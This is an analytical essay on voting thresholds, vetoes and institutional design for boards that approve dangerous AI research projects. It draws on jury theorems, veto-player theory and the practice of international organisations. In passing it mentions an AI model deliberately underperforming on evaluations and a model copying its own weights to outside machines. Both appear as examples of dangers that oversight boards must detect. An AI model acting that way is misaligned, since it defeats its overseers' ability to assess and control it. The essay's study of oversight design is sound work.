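When nine board members read the same report, their votes aren't independent. A secret ballot stops them from copying one another, but they still share evidence, training and methods, so misleading evidence pushes them all towards the same error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to treat votes as independent just because no voter influenced another.

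Suppose a nine-member board relies only on a test that misses a dangerous capability in 5% of the models that have it. When the test misses the capability, all nine members vote yes, so the board approves 5% of dangerous projects whether the rules require five votes or nine.

Members with some judgement of their own do only a little better. Suppose a dangerous project that the test misses looks exactly like a safe one, so each member approves it 80% of the time. Suppose also that members are as accurate as before when the test catches the danger. A five-vote rule then approves 6.8% of dangerous projects, a six-vote rule 4.9%, a seven-vote rule 3.7% and unanimity 0.7%. From seven votes upwards, nearly all of the reduction comes from refusing projects that look safe, and unanimity also refuses 87% of the projects that are safe.

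The quality of the test also limits how confident the board can be. The test clears one dangerous project in 20, so if it always clears safe projects, a clean result multiplies the odds of safety by 20, from 9 to 180. Yes votes cannot raise the odds above 180, because the members cannot detect what the test has missed. With a loss ratio of 1,000, the board should refuse the project even if all nine members want to approve it.

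A better test can solve this problem. The miss rate must be below 0.9% to justify approval at a ratio of 1,000. If two tests each miss 5% of dangers and their errors are independent, together they would miss 0.25% and bring the odds to 3,600. A second evaluation by a different team, using different methods, could therefore justify an approval that nine signatures on the first evaluation could not. The methods have to differ because a model that deliberately underperforms on one test may do the same on a close copy.

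A more realistic jury theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for evidence that sometimes misleads everyone. Adding members still improves the group's accuracy, but only up to roughly the probability that the evidence supports the right answer, so a larger board cannot make up for a bad evaluation.

Unanimity can even be a warning that members are not judging independently. *When Consensus Acquits* studies a Talmudic rule that a court could not convict if all its judges agreed, and interprets it as a check on whether the judges were free to disagree. An AI board need not reject unanimous approvals, but it can track how often they occur. Nine independent members who are each right 80% of the time would all approve a given safe project only 13% of the time. If nearly every vote is unanimous, the members are either far more accurate than that or relying on the same source.

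Discussion gives each board member more information, but it also makes their reasons more alike, so their votes are less independent. A board can keep some of the benefits of both discussion and independence by having members write down a provisional vote, with reasons, before they meet. It could also give two members the raw test results before they see the summary.

### Voting against one's own judgement

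Even members who all want the same outcome may have a reason to vote against what they believe. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) used a model of a jury to show that such voting can defeat the purpose of requiring unanimity, which is to prevent the conviction of innocent people. The same reasoning applies to a research board that requires unanimity to prevent the approval of dangerous projects.

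Suppose the board requires all nine votes for a project with a loss ratio of 100, although the formula gives a threshold of only six. One member believes the project is dangerous. Their no vote changes the result only if the other eight vote yes, since otherwise the project fails anyway, so the member considers only that case. If the other eight voted honestly, the odds of safety would be 9 × 4⁷, or 147,456 to 1, even after counting the member's own doubt. That is far above the loss ratio of 100, so the member should vote yes.

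Every doubter can reason this way, and if they all do, a yes vote no longer means much. The reasoning settles at a point where a doubter has nothing to gain from voting either way. Let *s* be the chance that a doubter votes yes. Each member then votes yes on a safe project with probability 0.8 + 0.2*s* and on a dangerous one with probability 0.2 + 0.8*s*. A doubter is indifferent when

9 × ¼ × [(0.8 + 0.2*s*) / (0.2 + 0.8*s*)]⁸ = 100

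which gives *s* = 0.44. The resulting error rates are worse than those of the six-vote rule on both counts.

| Rule and behaviour | Dangerous projects approved | Safe projects refused | Points over 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six votes, honest members | 0.31% | 8.6% | 79 |
| Nine votes, honest members | 0.00005% | 87% | 12 |
| Nine votes, strategic members | 0.48% | 66% | 26 |

The points are calculated as before, except that each false approval loses 100 points. Enlarging the board does not help. In this example, when approval must be unanimous, a board of five strategic members approves 0.34% of dangerous projects, while a board of nine approves 0.48%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that a larger jury may likewise convict more innocent defendants.

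The first reply to them is also in the last column of the table, which shows that strategic members do better than honest ones under the unanimity rule. Fabrizi, Lippert and colleagues (2024), in *Unanimity under Ambiguity*, credit the economist Andrew McLennan with the general result that no member of a group with a shared goal ever has a reason to abandon the best plan the group could follow. The fault therefore lies in the rule, not in the members' strategic voting.

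If members are equally able, the threshold that makes the best use of honest votes is also the one under which members should vote honestly. With six votes required, a doubter's vote changes the result only when five others vote yes and three vote no. Counting the doubter's own view, the split is five to four and the odds are 36 to 1, below the required 100, so the doubter is right to vote no. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that under any other threshold, at least one member could improve the board's decisions by sometimes voting against their own judgement. An organisation that requires a few extra votes to be safe may therefore get less protection than the error table suggests.

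*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) objected that real juries, unlike those in the model, can end in a mistrial and have members who talk to one another. Coughlan showed that with either feature, honest voting becomes a stable choice under fairly general conditions, and unanimity performs better than any other rule.

Povilonis (2026) explains that in 49 US states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and otherwise it is hung and the trial ends in a mistrial. A single juror can therefore change the result when everyone else favours acquittal as well as when everyone else favours conviction, so jurors no longer have reason to consider only the case where the others favour conviction. Most research boards differ from these juries because a failed vote means refusal. They would come closer if a split vote sent the project back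 for more tests.

The point about communication applies better to boards. Members who share a goal can tell one another their doubts before voting, so nobody has to guess what the others saw. This works less well if members keep their doubts to themselves. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought."

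Fabrizi and colleagues model jurors who cannot settle on one prior probability of guilt, only a range, and who judge each choice by its worst case within that range. Unanimity can then work so badly that a different pattern of voting would reduce both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, yet the jurors have no individual reason to adopt it. Vagueness about the evidence does much less damage than vagueness about the prior, and generally makes the more serious error rarer. The problem with vague priors seems especially relevant to new AI models, because a board reviewing a model more capable than any it has seen will probably have a vague prior.

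*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested the theory on groups of three and six people, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, much as the theory predicts. But as groups, they produced fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, while the theory predicts more.

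People do vote strategically, but the evidence doesn't show that requiring unanimity backfires in practice. On a research board, members would probably defer to their colleagues rather than calculate whether their vote is pivotal. A member with doubts might see eight confident colleagues, assume they have checked, and approve. Provisional written votes would also help with this, because they record the member's doubts before the member learns that nobody else shares them.

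### When members want different things

The discussion so far applies to members who share a goal and disagree only about the facts. If they disagree because a project would benefit some people and harm others, a no vote is a sign that someone expects to be harmed, and more yes votes do not make that harm less likely.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this kind of disagreement in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They ask which rule a person would choose before knowing which side of future votes they will be on. That person faces the same trade-off that Posner and Sykes describe. As the rule requires more votes, the expected harm from being outvoted falls, reaching zero only at unanimity, while the time and effort needed to reach agreement rise slowly at first and then steeply. The best rule minimises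 the sum of the two.

The steep rise near unanimity comes from bargaining. If a proposal needs six votes out of nine and one supporter makes unreasonable demands, the others can try to replace that vote. If it needs all nine, no one can be replaced, so each member can try to claim most of the benefit in exchange for agreeing. The invented figures below show the effect for a routine decision and for a grave one in which being outvoted is ten times as bad.

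| Votes required | Cost of reaching agreement | Cost of being outvoted, routine | Total, routine | Cost of being outvoted, grave | Total, grave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 40 | 42 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 30 | 34 |
| 7 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 20 | 27 |
| 8 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 10 | 25 |
| 9 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The best rule is five votes for the routine decision and eight for the serious one. This is a separate argument for tiers from the one based on the formula. Buchanan and Tullock also conclude that a group should normally use more than one rule, with stricter rules for decisions that could harm its members more. They add in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that if only the time and effort of reaching agreement mattered, it would be most efficient to let one person decide everything.

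They treat simple majority as just one point on the curve. In 1969 the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor made the case for simple majority by asking which rule gives a member the best chance of getting their way, whether by passing what they like or blocking what they dislike. If each of nine members is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, independently of the rest, a member gets their way 64% of the time when five votes are required. The figure is 61% for six votes, 55% for seven and barely above 50% for nine. Requiring more than five votes hurts members who want to pass a proposal more than it helps members who want to block one.

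In that argument, an unwanted approval and an unwanted refusal are equally bad. This may be about right for deciding who gets the next batch of chips, but it fits dangerous research poorly, because a wrong approval there usually does more harm than a wrong refusal.

The threshold rises again if each opponent would lose more than each supporter would gain. Suppose the board wants to approve a project only if the supporters' total benefit exceeds the opponents' total harm. Seven supporters then outweigh two opponents as long as each opponent loses less than 3.5 times what each supporter gains. The table compares these limits with those from the formula for judgement, again assuming that 90% of proposals are safe.

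| Votes required | Highest *L*/*G* if members differ in judgement | Highest harm per opponent, relative to benefit per supporter, if they differ in interests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 576 | 2 |
| 7 | 9,216 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 147,456 | 8 |
| 9 | About 2.4 million | No limit |

At a ratio of ten, the board therefore needs five of its nine votes when members disagree about the facts, and all nine when they disagree about who should bear the harm. If seven members vote yes on a factual question, that is good evidence that the two who vote no are mistaken. But if the two who vote no represent countries that would suffer the damage, they are probably right about that damage, whatever the other seven think.

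To tell questions of judgement from questions of interests, a board can ask whether its members would still disagree if they all knew exactly what would happen. They would then agree on whether a model can copy its own weights to outside machines, so that is a question of judgement. They might still disagree about where to put a data centre that might attract an attack, which is mostly a question of interests. Many votes involve both.

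When members' interests clash, compensation can partly replace a higher threshold. Buchanan and Tullock make a similar point about charging the people who benefit from a public service, since fewer members then need the power to block. If the country hosting the data centre received better protection or a larger share of the income, it would have less reason to hold out. But compensation cannot correct a mistake of fact, and paying a member to drop a well-founded safety objection would only deprive the board of information.

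Their argument also depends on members not knowing which side of a vote they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that it has little relevance when coalitions are predictable and one starts with a clear advantage. The founders of an international AI project would know who leads in chips and models, so each would favour rules that suit its own position. A neutral calculation can inform their negotiations but is unlikely to settle them. It also leaves out harm to people without a seat on the board, unless the members deliberately include it.

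### Experts, state delegates or both

Experts are the natural choice for questions of judgement, and delegates for questions about the interests of the groups they represent. Giving both equal votes on one board can make its answers to factual questions less accurate.

The best weight for an independent voter who is right with probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), as *Are two better than one* explains. A majority vote of three people is therefore more accurate than the best of them alone only if the other two have weights that add up to more than the best member's. An expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2. Two colleagues who are each right 75% of the time have weights of 1.1 each, so adding them doesn't change the accuracy. If they are each right only 70% of the time, a majority vote of all three is right 87% of the time, and the board would do better to ask the expert alone.

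The same thing can happen on a board of nine. Three independent experts who are each right 90% of the time reach the correct decision by majority vote 97% of the time. If six state delegates who are each right 60% of the time join them with equal votes, the figure falls to 91%, so the error rate roughly triples.

In practice, nobody can measure members' accuracy well enough to give them exact weights, and states would fight over the numbers. The experts' advantage also shrinks if they are less independent than the example assumes. Three specialists who trained in the same laboratory may all overlook a danger that a less expert outsider might notice. Schuett and colleagues also favor diverse boards, which they think are more likely to identify unprecedented risks. They expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise.

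An international project could put the two questions to separate bodies. A board of experts would decide whether the safety case is sound, using a threshold from the formula. State delegates would then decide whether their countries want the project, using a rule they have negotiated, but could not approve a project the experts had rejected. The drawback is that a second vote blocks more safe projects. If the experts wrongly reject 26% of safe projects and the delegates reject 10% of the rest, about a third of safe projects are rejected. The delegates may also start to repeat the experts' work, so the rules should require them to refer safety objections to the experts.

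A national project or a company can use one board of experts for safety decisions, but it still has to prevent commercial or political interests from being presented as technical judgements. Schuett and colleagues say that members with a conflict of interest must abstain. If the required majority is calculated from all members, not only those voting, an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. Naming substitutes in advance would keep the threshold at the intended level.

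Most existing AI ethics boards have 10 to 20 members, according to Schuett and colleagues. A smaller board agrees more easily, but one member's conflict of interest has more influence. The choice of the first members matters even more than their number. Google announced an eight-member advisory council and shut it down a week later, after protests over who was on it. Schuett and colleagues therefore suggest that a special committee will often be the best way to choose the first members.

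They would let the board choose its later members, because otherwise the company could change the board's direction over time. They also think removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and that no one should be removed for how they voted. Without that protection, a director one vote short of the required seven would need only to replace one of the three members who voted no.

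## Who should hold a veto

Even when approval requires seven of nine votes, a board can overrule two members who have noticed something the other seven missed. A veto lets a single member who is right block a project, but it gives the same power to one who is mistaken or wants something in return.

### What a veto protects

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a *veto player* as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The US president is one, and so are the House and the Senate, each of which decides by a vote. Tsebelis, a political scientist, wanted a single way to compare very different governments, so he looked at how hard it is to change the law in each.

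He gives every player an *ideal point*, the outcome that player likes best, and assumes that players prefer outcomes closer to it. A player agrees to a change only if the new outcome is closer to the player's ideal point than the *status quo*, the outcome already in force. The changes that all veto players would accept form the *winset*, and if it is empty, nothing can change.

Suppose the countries in a joint AI project must agree on how many months of outside testing a new model needs before staff may use it. The current rule is two months. Country A wants four, so it prefers any figure between two and six to the current rule. The table adds other countries with vetoes one at a time.

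| Country added | Ideal number of months | Changes it would accept | Changes that all countries so far would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Between 2 and 6 | Between 2 and 6 |
| B | 10 | Between 2 and 18 | Between 2 and 6 |
| C | 7 | Between 2 and 12 | Between 2 and 6 |
| D | 1 | Between 0 and 2 | None |

Country C's veto makes no difference. C's ideal point lies between those of A and B, so C likes every change that they both like. Tsebelis calls such a player *absorbed*. Country D's veto blocks every change the others want, because D wants less testing than the current rule requires and they want more.

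A new veto player can remove options from the winset but never add any, so more vetoes make change harder. Distance between the players also makes change harder, because the status quo is more likely to lie between them, as it does between D and the rest. If the countries also had to agree on the number of outside testers, each country's acceptable outcomes would form a circle around its ideal point, and the winset would be the area where all the circles overlap. Moving the ideal points further apart generally shrinks that area.

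A veto adds no further check when its holder agrees with the other decision-makers, and that can change with the person in the post. In France, the president's power to refuse to sign government ordinances matters little when the president and the parliamentary majority are on the same side. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign, but the majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not block. A research organisation could have both problems. A head of safety whom the director picked for sharing the director's views would add no further check, and a veto over training runs would be worth little if the team could resubmit the same work as an evaluation.

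Some vetoes come from alliances. In a parliament of five equal parties, any three make a majority, so no party has a veto. Once three form a stable coalition, each of the three can stop a law by withdrawing its support. On a nine-member board that needs five votes to pass a decision, five members who agreed to pass only what they all supported would each gain a veto that isn't in the board's rules.

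### Permissions and restrictions

Tsebelis points out that stability is desirable only to someone who likes the status quo. A veto over a board's decisions on AI research is therefore a safeguard only if research needs approval before it starts. If research is allowed until the board restricts it, a veto holder can block the restriction, and dangerous research stays legal.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) is a study of AI chips with a built-in processor that would enforce internationally agreed rules. In the basic design, a few major states or blocs would all have to sign every new set of rules. Aarne and Petrie warn that the most risk-tolerant signatory would largely determine how much risk everyone runs. Suppose three signatories would tolerate a 1%, a 3% and a 10% chance of a serious accident, and new evidence puts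 the risk of some kind of training at 5%. The first two want to ban it, but the third refuses to sign, so the training continues.

Under this design, each set of rules expires after a period such as three months and the chips then lock, which shifts the advantage to signatories who refuse to renew. If all three had to sign the renewal, the most cautious of them could end any training with a risk above 1%, but could also shut down every chip, including those doing harmless work. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the signatories, such as a majority, extend the current rules. In the example, the two who object to a 5% risk could then make the rules lapse only if both refused to sign.

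A research organisation can apply the same idea more simply by allowing vetoes only against approvals. A veto holder could stop a training run from starting or from passing a checkpoint. Nobody could veto a pause, an inspection or a lower compute limit, whereas under the MIRI draft the United States and China could each do so. Approvals should also expire, because a permanent approval becomes part of the status quo, which a veto can then protect.

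### The price of each extra veto

If each veto holder wrongly blocks one sound project in ten, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* holders blocks a sound project is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 19% for two holders, 41% for five and 61% for nine.

Vetoes stop dangerous projects as well as sound ones, so the benefit has to be weighed against the loss. The next table starts with the nine-member board from the previous section, where approval takes six votes and each member is right 80% of the time. It then adds veto holders from outside the board, each of whom blocks 80% of dangerous projects and 10% of sound ones. As before, ten in every 100 proposals are dangerous, approving a sound project earns one point, and approving a dangerous one loses 1,000.

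| Veto holders | Sound projects refused by the board or a veto | Dangerous projects approved | Points over 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 0.31% | 52 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.06% | 68 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.01% | 65 |
| 5 | 46% | 0.0001% | 49 |
| 9 | 65% | Almost none | 32 |

A single veto is well worth having, and does better than raising the approval threshold to seven votes, which scores 63 points. A second veto blocks more good work than its added protection justifies, and an organisation with five vetoes does worse than one with none.

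The first veto holder is valuable because their errors are independent of the board's. The holder needs enough staff and computing power to run separate tests, so that their errors stay independent.

When any one actor can go ahead alone, by contrast, each additional actor makes a harmful decision more likely. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose several laboratories have each discovered the same training method and must decide whether to publish it. Publication would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a one-in-ten chance of concluding the opposite. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 19% for two laboratories, 41% for five and 61% for nine. Even if all of them are careful and well-meaning, the one that most overestimates the benefits decides for everybody.

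Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that when each member of a group can act alone, members should give weight to what the others think, for example by acting only if most of the group would. A veto goes further and lets the most pessimistic person decide. For an irreversible step such as publication, it is often better to risk wrongly holding back than wrongly going ahead. However, a veto inside an organisation cannot stop an outside laboratory that needs nobody's consent.

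### Majority rule with a veto

Some organisations could not exist unless every member had a veto. They usually adopt unanimity, under which a single no vote blocks a proposal. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, argue that these organisations should instead let each member choose between yes, no and veto, and pass a proposal if it gets enough yes votes and no vetoes.

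In one model of voting, some members may have private reasons to oppose a proposal whatever its merits. The rest share a goal, and each has imperfect evidence about whether the proposal is good. A member with private reasons will block the proposal both under unanimity and under a rule that separates a no vote from a veto, so the two rules give different results only when everyone shares the goal. Under unanimity, a member with a mild doubt must either block the proposal or hide the doubt by voting yes. Under the other rule, that member can express the doubt by voting no without blocking the proposal single-handedly.

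Their simplest example has three members and a proposal that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each member's evidence is right two-thirds of the time. If the group adopts the proposal whenever at least two members have favourable evidence, it is right 74% of the time, which is the best it can do. Under unanimity, members with unfavourable evidence vote yes about a third of the time, for the strategic reasons that Feddersen and Pesendorfer identified, and the group is right only 65% of the time. Under majority rule with a veto, the group is right 74% of the time.

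Bouton and colleagues prove that the advantage holds for any group size and any accuracy of evidence. As long as members with the shared goal are equally cautious, every member, including those with private reasons to object, can expect to do at least as well as under unanimity. Their calculations for three-member groups gave the same ranking when some members were more cautious than others.

In the earlier example of a nine-member board with a loss ratio of 100, strategic members under unanimity refused 66% of sound projects. If six yes votes were enough and every member also had a veto, a board with a shared goal would refuse only 8.6% of sound projects and approve fewer dangerous ones too. A member should then veto only on evidence strong enough to outweigh eight colleagues who vote yes, which in this example means evidence about 5,900 times as likely to appear if the project is dangerous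 as if it is sound. Logs of the model copying its own weights might qualify, but an uneasy feeling about the safety case would not.

*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) tested the idea on 864 people at the University of Bonn, in groups of nine. A computer chose a red or a blue jar at random. Each participant privately saw one ball from it, whose colour matched the jar 70% of the time, and the group then voted on which jar it was. Red counted as the status quo, so a veto made the group's choice red. Everyone earned more if the group chose correctly.

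In a second version, the blue jar held 99 blue balls and one red, while the red jar held 30 red balls and 70 blue. Drawing a red ball therefore nearly proved that the jar was the red one, much as one reliable test result might prove that a model is dangerous. The table shows how often groups chose the wrong jar in the second half of each session, after they had time to learn.

| Rule | Wrong when each ball was weak evidence | Wrong when one red ball was nearly proof |
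|---|---|---|
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |

With weak evidence, unanimity tripled the number of mistakes, nearly all of them wrong decisions to keep the status quo. When one ball could settle the question, simple majority did badly because the other members could outvote the person who had seen it. In that version, the difference between the two rules with vetoes was not statistically significant. Only majority with a veto did well in both versions, which is a strong reason for a board to use it if it cannot know beforehand what kind of evidence a project will produce.

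In another version of the experiment, changing the ballot's labels but not the rule raised mistakes with weak evidence from 12.7% to 36.3%. The button marked "red" cast a veto and the one marked "abstain" cast a plain no, so many people who saw a red ball cast a veto by pressing "red". Bouton and colleagues doubt that such labels would mislead experienced diplomats. Still, a board can easily print "no" and "veto" as separate choices and ask for a written reason next to "veto".

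There are other reasons for caution. If members come to believe that nobody ever casts a plain no, the rule works like unanimity, although this did not happen in the experiment. Members who share a goal and can talk freely before voting may do well under either rule. Participants lost the same amount from both kinds of mistake, whereas in dangerous research the two are seldom equally harmful. They also could not use a veto to demand something in return.

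### When nobody can enforce the decision

States often keep unanimity because nobody can force a sovereign government to obey a vote it has lost, a reason that has little to do with pooling evidence. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) starts from this problem and studies joint actions that work only if every member takes part. A pause in frontier training could be one, since a single country that kept going might undo it.

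An outvoted country will comply only if it expects future cooperation to be worth more than it would gain by defecting now. Suppose nine countries vote on a series of proposals, and each country is equally likely to favour or oppose any of them. When a proposal goes ahead, each supporter gains 2 and each opponent loses 3. The total is positive if at least six countries are in favour, so a six-vote rule would be best if somebody could enforce it. Under that rule, each country would gain an average of about 0.15 per proposal. An outvoted country avoids a loss of 3 by defecting, so it has reason to comply only if it expects at least about 20 more proposals.

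If the organisation might not last that long, requiring seven or eight votes would not help. An outvoted country would still save 3 by defecting, and it would have less to lose because the organisation would pass fewer worthwhile proposals. Maggi and Morelli prove that the best workable rule is then unanimity, under which no government has to act against its own interest. A serious drawback is that all nine countries would agree on only one proposal in 512.

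The same reasoning explains why an organisation might use different rules for different subjects. If opponents of one unusually serious proposal stood to lose 30 instead of 3, they would comply only if they expected about 200 ordinary proposals to follow. Maggi and Morelli find conditions under which majority rule works for technical questions while sensitive ones need unanimity, and note that the European Union divides its decisions in much this way. Majority rule is also easier to sustain when members' interests are more alike or when the winners can compensate the losers.

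For AI, it matters whether carrying out a decision requires the cooperation of the countries that lost the vote. A joint laboratory that controls its own computers can refuse a training run without anyone's help, so a rule requiring six of nine votes can work there. A treaty that requires a country to stop a run on its own territory depends on that country's consent, whatever the voting rule. Technical controls over chips could reduce this dependence, provided the country could not disable them.

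Maggi and Morelli assume that members are equals who cannot foresee which side of a future vote they will be on. They conjecture that if some countries had less to lose from a breakdown, the best rule might give only those countries vetoes. Caro-Burnett (2020), in *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations*, extends the model to unequal members and finds that the best rule gives them different voting weights and, under some conditions, resembles that of the United Nations Security Council. Both models explain why powerful states might receive extra votes or vetoes, but neither implies that those states are better at judging danger.

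### How much power a veto gives

The Shapley–Shubik index, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published in 1954, measures how unequal such an arrangement is. In the calculation, members join a coalition in favour of a proposal one at a time. The member whose arrival gives the coalition enough support to pass the proposal is *pivotal*. A member's index is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which that member is pivotal, and the members' shares add up to 100%.

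The Security Council has 15 members and needs nine votes to pass a substantive decision. The five permanent members each have a veto. For one of the ten elected members to be pivotal, it must arrive ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three other elected ones. There are C(9, 3) ways to choose those three, 8! orders for the eight earlier arrivals and 6! for the six later ones, out of 15! orders in all:

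C(9, 3) × 8! × 6! / 15! = 0.0019

Each elected member therefore has 0.19% of the power. The ten together have 1.9%, which leaves 98.1% for the permanent members, or 19.6% each. By this measure, a permanent member is about 105 times as powerful as an elected one.

A single veto on a nine-member board has a milder effect. If approval takes six votes, the member with the veto is pivotal whenever they arrive sixth or later. That gives them four-ninths (44%) of the power and each other member 7%. If approval takes seven votes, the veto holder's share falls to 33%, because the other members can also block more easily.

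The 44% figure also applies to the United States in Forethought's plan as long as only the founders vote. The plan's draft treaty omits the separate count of founders, which would raise the American share to 100%.

The index treats every order in which members could join a coalition as equally likely, so it ignores alliances. It also leaves out abstentions, which matter because a permanent member of the Security Council can abstain without blocking a resolution. Most importantly, a high score does not mean that a member can get what it wants. A veto holder with 44% of the power can block any proposal alone but still needs five colleagues to approve one.

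### Kinds of veto

A designer can choose who holds a veto, how long it lasts, whether anyone can override it and what it covers. Most of the types of veto below can be combined.

| Kind of veto | What it guards against | How a holder or opponent might abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Held by a state | A majority that imposes serious harm on one country | The state demands unrelated favours or shields its own developers |
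| Held by an expert safety body | Commercial or political pressure to accept a weak safety case | The experts set a standard nobody can meet, or the director fills the body with allies |
| Suspensive, meaning that it only delays | Haste | Several holders use it in turn until the project is out of date |
| Open to override | One person's error or stubbornness | The board overrides every veto as a matter of routine |
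| Limited to listed subjects | Vetoes over ordinary business | Teams describe a project so that it falls outside the list |
| Valid only with written reasons | Vetoes for motives the holder would not admit | The holder invents a technical pretext |

A safety body's veto is a judgement about facts, so it can be wrong, and a large enough majority should be able to override it. The size of that majority can be calculated with the formula from the previous section. A body that blocks 80% of dangerous projects and 10% of sound ones is eight times as likely to veto a dangerous project as a sound one, so its veto divides the odds that a project is safe by eight. Its consent multiplies those odds by 4.5. With a loss ratio of 1,000, the board should need six votes if the body consents and seven if it objects. That rule earns 72 points over 100 proposals, compared with 68 for an absolute veto. If the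 body misjudged only one in 20 dangerous projects and one in 20 sound ones, overriding it should take eight votes.

This calculation also assumes that the board and the safety body have independent evidence. If the body objects because of a test the board has not seen, the members cast their earlier votes without that evidence. The board should have to read the body's reasons and vote again before it can override the objection. Written reasons also show the engineers what to fix.

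A state's veto often concerns its own exposure to harm. Even a large majority of the other members is no better placed to judge that exposure, so letting them override the veto makes less sense. It is safer to make the veto absolute but narrow. For example, a country that hosts a data centre could block the storage of a dangerous model's weights there, but not elsewhere.

A narrow veto is also harder to trade for concessions. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state whose signature is needed to keep the world's AI chips running could demand large concessions for signing. The danger would be greatest if that state had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, since its refusal would then disable only everyone else's. They also give the opposing view that such leverage could be useful, because it might force the leading states to share the benefits of AI or accept more safety measures.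 That is a reasonable hope for a small country with no other influence. But if a state consents in exchange for concessions, its decision no longer shows what it thinks of the risk, and the project goes ahead just as dangerous as before.

Requiring a reason that concerns the project itself makes such bargains more awkward but doesn't prevent them. Some honest reasons may also be secret, for instance if a country's intelligence service has learned that someone plans to steal the model. The rules could let a state give such evidence confidentially to the safety body, which would tell the board only whether it supports the objection.

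When members will not accept an absolute veto, a suspensive veto, which only delays a decision, may be a workable compromise. The British House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop them. AI research moves too fast for a year's delay, but 30 days might be enough to repeat a disputed test. At their recent pace, the largest training runs would grow by about 14% in that time. The rules should allow only one suspension per proposal, whoever asks for it, because otherwise nine members could take turns and delay a project for nine months. The member who asks for the suspension should have to name the test or document that could change the result, because the delay is useful only if someone uses it to gather evidence.

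## How voting rules have worked in international institutions

States have used majorities, weighted votes and vetoes for well over a century, and the record of what followed is the best evidence of how governments behave under a voting rule. None of the votes concerned AI, and most were about money, policy or sanctions.

### What 266 organisations chose

The political scientists Daniel Blake and Autumn Lockwood Payton collected the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. According to Forethought, about 45% used majority voting, 35% required unanimity and 20% used weighted voting. Each organisation is counted once, by the rule its highest body used for ordinary business, so the figures don't show which ones had tiered rules.

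Smaller organisations are more likely to choose unanimity. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, an organisation that focuses on neither security nor economics has about a 50% chance of choosing it with five founding members, 25% with 15, and almost zero with more than 40. A focus on security raises the chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points. Banks and funds, which depend on rich members' money, are 76 percentage points more likely to weight their votes.

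States would see an international AI project as a security matter and would also have to pay for it, so they might ask for both vetoes and votes in proportion to investment. ITER, a fusion reactor that the European Union (EU), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building together, has both. The EU holds about 45% of the weighted votes and the others about 9% each, but the budget, new members and the choice of director-general require unanimity.

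These patterns show what states would accept, which may differ from what works. *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) surveys the main systems and finds all of them controversial and unsatisfactory. Forethought's examples suggest why. The United Nations General Assembly decides easily by majority, but powerful states made sure its resolutions would not bind them. Developing countries complain that weighted voting leaves them underrepresented at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, has no weighted voting, and the United States refused to join.

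Posner and Sykes attribute the trouble with these voting rules less to great-power politics than to the intellectual difficulty of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests. They argue that *quadratic voting* could, in theory, do both. Members buy votes from a budget, and the price is the square of the number bought, so three votes cost nine times as much as one. Members then tend to buy votes in proportion to how much they care. If seven members would each gain 1 from a project and two would each lose 5, the opponents would outvote the supporters by ten to seven.

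Posner and Sykes accept that the idea may be too unusual to adopt soon. It would also work only for disputes over interests, because a member who cares intensely may still be wrong about whether a model is dangerous.

### Organisations that rarely vote

Many organisations have formal voting rules but usually decide by consensus, and Lockwood Payton (2010) asks why states sometimes adopt both procedures. The formal rule still matters when no vote is held. Directors on the IMF's Executive Board, which handles daily business, know how many votes each of them holds, so once a proposal has enough support to pass, its opponents gain little by insisting on a count. The Inter-American Development Bank has withdrawn proposed loans without a vote because they would have been defeated.

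Consensus also seems to have become more common. Blake and Payton group it with unanimity, and this combined category is more common relative to majority voting among organisations founded later.

A research board should be wary of deciding by consensus, because it leaves no record of who had doubts. Without that record, nobody can check later which members judged projects well or whether the threshold was right.

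### Six bodies with tiers

The following bodies already use different voting rules for different decisions. In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the 27 member states vote on laws.

| Body | How members share votes | Lower tier | Higher tier | Who can block the higher tier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | Mostly by economic size | More than half of the votes cast | 70% or 85% of all votes | The United States, at 85% |
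| Intelsat, 1964–1973 | By expected use | Simple majority | The US votes plus another 12.5% | The United States |
| Intelsat, from 1973 | By use, with the US at no more than 40% | Simple majority | Two-thirds of votes, or all governors but three | Nobody |
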